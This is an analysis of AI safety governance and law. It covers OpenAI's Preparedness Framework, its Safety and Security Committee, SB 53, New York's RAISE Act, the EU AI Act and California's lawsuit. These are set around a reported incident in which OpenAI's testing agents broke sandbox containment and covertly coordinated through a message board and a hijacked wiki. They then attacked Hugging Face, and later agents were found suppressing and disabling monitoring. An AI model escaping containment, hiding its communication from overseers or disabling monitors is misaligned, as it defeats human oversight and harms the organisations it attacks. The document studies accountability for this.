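Critics have a better case if they cite a less noticed sentence. OpenAI promised that if it found "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it would check the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. The events of 27 June and 5 July were surely such evidence. OpenAI could say that the sentence is about safeguards for deployed models, but its appendix lists sandboxing, the isolation that failed here, among the safeguards against misaligned models.

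OpenAI responded by rebuilding the service and closing the routes it knew about. It may also have reviewed whether its safeguards were sufficient, but outsiders cannot check. If it did, the people in charge lacked the most important fact, that the agents had been cooperating for weeks.

### Astra reaches the critical level

The framework's strictest rules apply to "Critical" models. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards to match. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

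That update did not happen in time. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. That month, Not For Private Gain observed that the April 2025 text was still in effect.

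The firm promise to halt matters more than the expectation, because missing an expectation is not a breach. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It can argue that it had specified the necessary standards by then, since the framework does not say they must be written into it. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising them "at the moment of need". Both may be right, because OpenAI could have specified the standards and still have written them in a hurry. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not break the promise to halt, though it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient against requirements it wrote after seeing what the model could do.

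OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These steps are evidence against the claim that developers always drop safety measures when they become burdensome. But OpenAI was by then under intense public scrutiny, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

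Whether the research model met OpenAI's definition of Critical has received less attention. OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to that definition. Yet it calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical. If the research model also qualified, OpenAI should have halted its development before the attack, but it did not stop all training and use of the model until 25 July. OpenAI could reply that the definition concerns what one model can do, whereas here hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. The Safety Advisory Group's assessment of the research model, if it made one, would help settle whether the model qualified.

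Finally, OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, so a review was due by April 2026. A review that changed nothing would have kept this promise, but a careful reviewer would have noticed that the text still did not reflect the corporate restructuring of October 2025. It is also unclear how many people were available for this work by the summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

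### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

The SSC had authority over safety at OpenAI, so the first open question is whether it had accurate information. No public evidence shows whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before 20 July.

The SSC had ways to find out about the agents' behaviour. Under the framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports from OpenAI's leadership. Fortune (2025) reported that the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, would also see the information that the for-profit board received about safety decisions. But Kolter could learn of the behaviour this way only if someone had told that board. Since the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it, a committee of part-time directors probably did not either.

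The emails described by the Times complicate this inference. If the account is accurate, top executives knew that some staff considered the testing unsafe. If Altman, who is also a director, received them, then one director had a warning, but that would not show that the SSC had one.

After 20 July, the committee certainly knew about the incident. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls, and it later said that the SSC was overseeing its review of the incident. When Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" on 25 July, OpenAI again pointed to the committee's involvement, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In its technical report, OpenAI described the SSC as providing independent oversight. None of these statements identifies anything the committee demanded,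 refused or changed. The SSC may have proposed the two-week pause, or the executives may have decided on it and informed the SSC afterwards.

Outside investigators have not filled the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June and the response to the July outage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI fired safety staff who had been involved in investigating the hack, so some of the people who could supply that reasoning have left.

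### Three explanations and the documents that would separate them

The public evidence leaves room for three accounts of the period before the attack.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Engineers and responders made mistakes, but OpenAI broke no promise and nobody kept from the board anything it was entitled to know | A decision by the Safety Advisory Group, made before July, that the tests fell outside the framework; or a report on the required safeguards, with logs showing that staff had them in place |
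| OpenAI broke a promise and the board never heard about it | A report listing safeguards that the tests lacked, and SSC papers from May to July that do not mention the problem |
| The board knew and did not act | An SSC briefing, agenda or email from before 7 July that describes the warnings, and minutes that record no response |

The dates on these documents matter because, if the Safety Advisory Group decided only in August that the tests had been outside the framework, the decision would look like an excuse. Gaps in the SSC's papers would be weaker evidence than a record that its members were told, because someone might have told one of them by phone. The most useful document may be the incident log for 5 to 7 July, which should show who approved the restart, what they had read, and whether anyone suggested asking a more senior person.

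The employees' emails could help show whether OpenAI's voluntary commitments failed and whether its board did. In the framework, OpenAI promised to track and investigate reports of possible violations. If the two employees reported a possible violation and executives merely told them to hurry, OpenAI broke that promise, whatever the rules for the tests were. If an executive forwarded the emails to the SSC, the board's conduct would come into question too.

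Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee of earlier incidents and what part the committee played in the decisions before the attack. California may be able to compel the answers. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state subpoenaed the company in late September.

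For now, the third explanation has the least support, because no public evidence shows that the SSC received the warnings before the attack. Choosing between the first two is harder. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which fits an engineering failure, but people decided to keep the test running in June and to restart it in July. Whether those decisions also broke a promise depends largely on how OpenAI had classified the tests.

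Astra is different because the SSC was receiving regular briefings by August. If OpenAI did break its promise to halt development, the committee could not plausibly claim that it didn't know about the model.

### Whether weak oversight caused a broken promise

Even if a critic proved that OpenAI had broken a promise and that its board was uninformed, blaming the board's lack of information would also require showing that a better-informed board would probably have kept OpenAI from breaking the promise.

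How long the SSC had to act before the first break-in at Hugging Face, on 11 July, would have depended on when it heard about the agents. It would have had about six weeks if it had heard in late May, 14 days from the June alert, and six days from the discovery on 5 July. Part-time directors could do a great deal in six weeks, but in six days they would probably have depended on a rule already in place, such as a ban on restarting tests after agents had broken their containment until someone outside the team approved.

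OpenAI is now writing rules on which events staff must escalate and who can stop a test or approve its restart. If the SSC had insisted on such rules in 2025, it might have prevented the attack even without hearing of the message board. Weak oversight could therefore have contributed to the attack even if no director ignored a warning.

The causation may also run the other way, with a vaguely written commitment leaving the board uninformed. The framework gave the SSC a right to ask for reports but did not list any incidents that staff had to report to the committee.

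Comparison with other companies offers little support for the oversight theory. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into real organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking tests, and news of a similar incident at Meta followed in August. Meta has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust, and its founder holds most of the votes. If the form of governance were decisive, all three companies would probably not have had the same kind of accident in the same summer.

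But the accidents were not equally serious, and Not For Private Gain's comparison suggests they had different causes. It attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to an outside vendor's configuration mistakes, which had left the models connected to the internet. Such mistakes can happen under any board. At OpenAI, the agents defeated the containment themselves and cooperated on a large scale, and some of the behaviour had begun during training. OpenAI was also the only one of the three companies to notice the problem early. Its managers and directors therefore had more opportunity to prevent the attack, and good oversight should have made the biggest difference there.

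Three companies are too few to show how much governance matters, and an accident can happen without a company breaking a promise. A proper comparison would need to establish what Anthropic and Meta had promised about their tests and whether anyone had warned their boards.

A better test of the link is OpenAI's failure to update its framework before Astra became Critical. The SSC did not need executives to tell it that the framework was old, because the document was public and had its date on the first page. From 7 August, the committee also should have known that a model might have reached the level for which the framework had no standards. If its minutes show that it pressed for the update and executives put it off, then weak oversight contributed to the lapse. If they show that it studied the new controls and decided that the update could wait, then the board was doing its job, and the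 dispute is about whether it judged well.

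## Enforcing published safety policies: disclosure and deception law

A published safety promise can become a legal duty in two ways. A legislature can require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, as California did with SB 53. Or a public official can sue a developer for deceiving people about its safety practices, under consumer laws much older than AI. California did this when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

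### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must still report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but the statute (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) penalizes only large developers for breaking these rules.

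Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the security of model weights, and the risks from models the company uses only internally. SB 53 sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own, but it holds each company to the approach described in its framework.

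SB 53 lets companies revise their safety frameworks. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that withdrew a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, would comply if it published the new text and its reasons in time. The 30-day window makes investigators' work slightly harder, because a company could operate under new wording for up to a month before outsiders can read it.

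SB 53 is much firmer about timing than the voluntary commitments were. By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google's late safety report would have violated SB 53, and Google's silence about outside testers probably would have too. Calling the release "experimental" would hardly have helped, because the statute's exemption is for models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them.

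SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A developer that breaks its framework and publicly claims to be following it therefore commits two violations. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so rivals, users and stockholders cannot. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation.

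*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. It argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good detailed rules, but that waiting would leave the public exposed, so the law should start by producing evidence. (One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.) AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point. The argument is reasonable, but SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives no official a right to inspect a developer's systems, so the state depends on what companies send it, on reports from employees and the public, and on the attorney general's ordinary subpoena power.

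### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

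A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack did not meet this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack injured nobody, and nothing published suggests damage on that scale.

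The fourth definition comes closest, since it requires no injury. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so it could say that the test was designed to elicit what they did. A critic could answer that the test was designed to elicit attacks on targets inside it, not an escape from OpenAI's own systems. But the critic would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and exploiting a software flaw isn't necessarily deception.

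A later discovery fits the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If any of them did so deceptively, and the danger was serious enough, OpenAI had to report it to the state. Outsiders may never find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised, aggregated information.

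A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request counts slightly against the view that developers resist every binding rule, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking cooperative at the time.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

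New York is preparing to enforce the act. A new state office opened registration for large developers in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up a dedicated team a week later. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours but will keep them out of public records too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New York's definition of a catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could well fall outside both laws.

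| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines available since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
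| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law because it requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, whatever their own policies say. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies may choose to sign a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, including a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state.

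An early test of the EU's incident rules involved OpenAI's agents, which had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September 2026. It also filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The report's timing determines whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it arrived. Outside researchers had found the wiki, and OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

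The Next Web also points out a gap in the EU rules. The duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) still argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. The disagreement may matter less here because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If only an unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for staying silent. The gap is awkward because developers often test their most capable models for months before selling them.

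### Missing risk tiers

In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, an early test of the law's requirement that companies follow their frameworks. The accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the dangers of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three for each, with matching safeguards.

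OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, and Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, writes that OpenAI's safety reports for these models mentioned no tiers and had no sections matching the four dangers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

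If OpenAI assigned tiers but kept them private, it may have broken the rule that a release-day report must summarise the results of assessments under the framework. If it never assigned them, it may have broken the duty to follow the framework. Its best defence is probably that it did the assessments under other names. This is plausible for hacking, because OpenAI tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and publicly rated Astra "Critical", so readers learned how dangerous it thought the model was. In that case, a missing tier would be a small violation, if it was one at all.

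The omission of loss of control is harder to explain. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of it, so readers have no rating under another name to consult. Unless OpenAI can show that it assessed this danger and summarised the results somewhere in its reports, the omission looks like a breach. The July attack had also demonstrated this same danger.

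### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither of them SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities sue to end a "public nuisance", something that harms or endangers a whole community.

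Under the unfair competition law, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be misled. It does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or that OpenAI intended to deceive. A company can mislead people with sentences that are each literally true, so deception is in this respect easier to establish than breach. For example, OpenAI's published account of how it monitored its coding agents contained no promise to monitor hacking tests, but a court could find that this account and others like it gave the public a false picture of how closely OpenAI watched its models.

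The California Attorney General's Office alleges roughly this. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly claimed to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an unpublished policy is not a commitment failure, since the company never made that promise to the public. In a deception case, though, it could be strong evidence that OpenAI knew its public description was wrong.

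The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said. California argues that the company's testing endangered anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the company should pay to make it safe. If the state wins on this claim, a developer could not escape liability by promising less. But courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In 2017 a California appeal court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer. Both cases involved dangers that had already caused physical injury, unlike the danger California alleges.

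OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, stronger safeguards, and the company's continuing work with the attorney general's office. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta support the first point, which could help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unreasonable by industry standards. That point is less useful against the deception claim, because OpenAI could have described its precautions inaccurately even if every developer had the same problem.

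The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the state's subpoenas. According to the complaint, the company handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even a regulator with subpoena power has struggled to get the records that would show what OpenAI's staff and directors knew. The state may get more now, because a judge can order the company to hand over evidence during a lawsuit.

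According to Boone, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties, which the unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. The total could still be large, because California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

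### The Federal Trade Commission and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to the Axios report *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC is requesting evidence and has not accused either company of breaking the law.

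The FTC's record with Facebook shows what such an inquiry can lead to. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about the privacy of their information. It paid no fine but accepted an order that exposed it to large fines for future misrepresentations about privacy. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. An FTC case over AI safety statements could likewise start with a modest settlement that turns vague promises into specific duties, followed by a large fine if the company violated them. This would take years, and the models would change many times in that period.

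Investors pose a greater legal threat to a developer once it lists its shares, as Anthropic did in November 2026. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the offering documents the company filed, without proving that the company knew it was false. For later statements, such as a blog post about safety testing, investors must show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. But courts generally presume that anyone who bought at the market price relied on the company's public statements, so thousands of small investors can sue together.

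The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own cases over misleading statements to investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that, after fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

Securities law has limited value as a safety remedy because it protects investors' money. To recover damages over a misleading blog post, investors normally have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out. If breaking a safety promise lets a company release a profitable model sooner, and the share price rises, they have lost nothing. Promises about the future are also hard to sue over, because a company that promises to halt development and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied. Investors would need evidence that it never meant to halt, or that it kept repeating the promise after deciding not to keep it.

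### Rules that companies write for themselves

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 leaves AI companies free to set their own terms: it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This is the law's main weakness. Under a voluntary system, an ambitious promise brings good publicity at little legal risk. Once the promise is binding, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may" and specific thresholds with general descriptions. Deception law also discourages detail, because a company that describes its precautions in detail makes more claims that prosecutors can check.

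Critics of OpenAI say that its Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than its voluntary policies, though it is broader in at least one respect, since it covers loss of control. A more basic problem is that it's unclear which of OpenAI's two frameworks the law requires it to follow. The promise to halt development of a "Critical" model is in the Preparedness Framework, so if only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, the state could not fine OpenAI for breaking it.

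The attorney general could argue that both documents count as frameworks under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI's statement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach would help the state. OpenAI could reply that the statute refers to a single framework and that the company has published one for this purpose. Until a court decides, developers have an incentive to keep their firmest promises in a document without legal force.

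SB 53 limits how much companies can weaken their policies, because they must address all ten subjects and publicly justify material changes. The EU is a further check on any developer that wants to sell there. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, and the four dangers in its Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the code requires signatories to assess. A minimum standard set by one large market can therefore affect what a company promises elsewhere, even where local law requires less.

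All the state laws also face federal opposition. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and March 2026 White House recommendations for a national law that would override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the national law included a duty to publish and follow a framework, the main change for companies would be having one set of rules instead of several. If it did not, published policies in California would become voluntary again, except to the extent that deception law makes companies follow them.

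### What a million dollars buys

Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in about eight minutes. If delaying a model cost the company 1% of one day's revenue, it would lose $1.8 million, more than the fine. In the two-company game, a fine makes pausing worthwhile only if it exceeds what a company gains by continuing, and a $1 million fine almost certainly falls short of that for a leading developer's major release.

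The number of violations could matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. The Midas Project's complaint involves three releases and four dangers. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing tier does. A court that counted each day of non-compliance could impose a much larger penalty, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations.

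The EU's fines grow with the company, since three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue at any size. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $2 billion, although the Commission would use the previous year's smaller turnover. A fine like that could change a launch decision if the company expected the Commission to impose it.

Comparing even a small fine with a developer's revenue leaves out the other effects of enforcement. A lawsuit can make internal records public, and a listed company may have to tell investors about it. A finding that a developer broke its own safety policy could also lose it government contracts or cautious business customers. These effects probably deter a large developer more than the fine itself does, but they depend on someone discovering the violation and the attorney general choosing to sue.

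### Who holds power after the fine

Disclosure and deception laws apply to the company, which pays any penalty. They don't change who appoints the directors, whether executives tell those directors the truth, or whether a dismissed chief executive can return. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance, but a framework that leaves every decision to the chief executive would satisfy that requirement. If Anthropic removed the Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers over Risk Reports from its policy, SB 53 could require it to explain the change publicly, but not to obtain the trustees' consent.

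SB 53 would have done little for OpenAI's board in November 2023, because no disclosure rule could have stopped the staff and Microsoft from taking the company's work elsewhere. The law might have helped slightly with the directors' complaint that they could not trust what they heard, since they could have compared their chief executive's account with published test results. It also requires companies to share employees' anonymous safety reports with directors every quarter.

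A legal duty can strengthen a board's position without giving it new powers. A director who wants to delay a launch because the safeguards are unfinished can now tell colleagues that going ahead would break the law. That argument is more persuasive than an appeal to the company's mission, and it applies equally to executives who dislike the board. But it works only when the company's safety framework, which executives usually write, clearly requires the delay.

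Cases like California's against OpenAI may reveal little about a board. The state sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but its complaint refers to them together as "OpenAI". A court could find that "OpenAI" misled the public without deciding whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the agents, or whether the committee should have acted.

Settlements and court orders can go further than the statutes behind them. To reduce Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions, the FTC's 2019 order required Facebook to create a board committee on privacy, with independent members whom only a supermajority of the directors could remove. California could seek something similar from OpenAI. But the Facebook order left Zuckerberg with a majority of shareholder votes and the power to choose most of the board, which limited the committee's independence.

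Boeing faced separate cases over the two kinds of failure. The $200 million settlement concerned what the company had told investors about the 737 MAX. In the other case, stockholders accused the directors of having no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers agreed in 2021 to pay the company $237.5 million. That case depended on board minutes and on what the directors had failed to ask, so the evidence about public statements would not have been enough.

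## Enforcing a nonprofit's purpose: charity regulators

Unlike SB 53, charity law lets a state attorney general sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting their legal duty to its purpose. This is the most direct legal remedy for a board failure, but it works only where a charity controls the company.

### Why an attorney general can step in

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors or vote them out, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to go to court for themselves. The law therefore bars nearly all of these beneficiaries from suing and has a public official act for them. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, its directors would face eight billion potential plaintiffs. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*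 (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, meaning "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case.

Delaware and California share the job of enforcing the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law defines its directors' duties. But it operates and holds assets in California, where the Supervision Act gives the attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charities, including those incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a May letter that it was complying with its legal obligations, and chose not to argue in the letter about how far his authority extended.

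An attorney general can demand records without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. They can also object to a deal that would move a charity's assets or change its purpose, and ask a court to stop it. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general won an injunction, and the trust abandoned the sale.

The strongest step a charity regulator can take is to sue the people in charge. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association (NRA) in 2020, and in 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, owed the NRA more than $4 million. The judge then barred LaPierre from paid office there for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor. The case took four years and was mostly about misspent money, which is much easier to prove than bad judgement about a dangerous technology.

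At OpenAI, the power to object has already changed the outcome of one dispute. The company's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with Bonta's office. In 2025 OpenAI dropped that plan and kept the nonprofit in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Elon Musk's lawsuit and a public campaign were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so the regulators may deserve only part of the credit. But investors would have been wary of a structure that two states might attack in court, which gave Jennings and Bonta a strong bargaining position.

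### Musk's lawsuit and the limits of private enforcement

Private citizens have few ways to enforce a charity's purpose. One is to become a "relator", someone who sues in the attorney general's name with permission. Musk applied for this status in California and Bonta's office refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing. Musk therefore had to argue that his donations, about $38 million, had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had given the money without conditions. Early in the case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's standing to sue a "toss-up".

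On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely", Fortune (2026) reported.

California allows three years to file a claim like Musk's about a charitable trust, and he and OpenAI disagreed about when those years began. According to the Daily Journal, Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk filed in 2024, so he needed the later date, but the jury didn't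 accept it.

The verdict form shows answers only to questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the verdict did not clear OpenAI of abandoning its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. Musk said he would appeal. An appeal court could revive the case, but appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

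An attorney general would have avoided most of Musk's difficulties. An attorney general has standing without having made a donation and, unlike Musk, does not own a competing AI company. California law also gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so if that period began in 2019, it ends in 2029. Bonta is unlikely to challenge the structure before then because he has since agreed not to oppose it, though he reserved his rights when he agreed.

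Musk's lawsuit failed, but it got directors and executives to testify publicly under oath, which the regulators had not done. Attorneys general mostly investigate and negotiate in private. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board, including the only account of the SSC delaying a model, comes from the lawsuit.

### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI settled with California and Delaware in late October 2025. California's terms are in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. The next day, Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions.

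The central condition is that, on safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On everything else, they can balance the mission against profit like the directors of any other PBC.

Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, complains that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security". The launch date of a new model could be a safety issue or a commercial one, and whoever classifies it also decides whether the directors may consider money.

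Even when everyone agrees that a matter concerns safety, a director might sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of its competitors, and therefore to launch on time. That director could obey the rule against considering stockholders' gains and still reach the decision stockholders would have wanted.

The SSC's powers are stronger than the mission rule because they concern actions rather than motives. The committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It is part of the nonprofit, and a separate contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to send that contract to California's attorney general and notify the office before any material change to the committee's authority. However, Not For Private Gain points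 out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's role.

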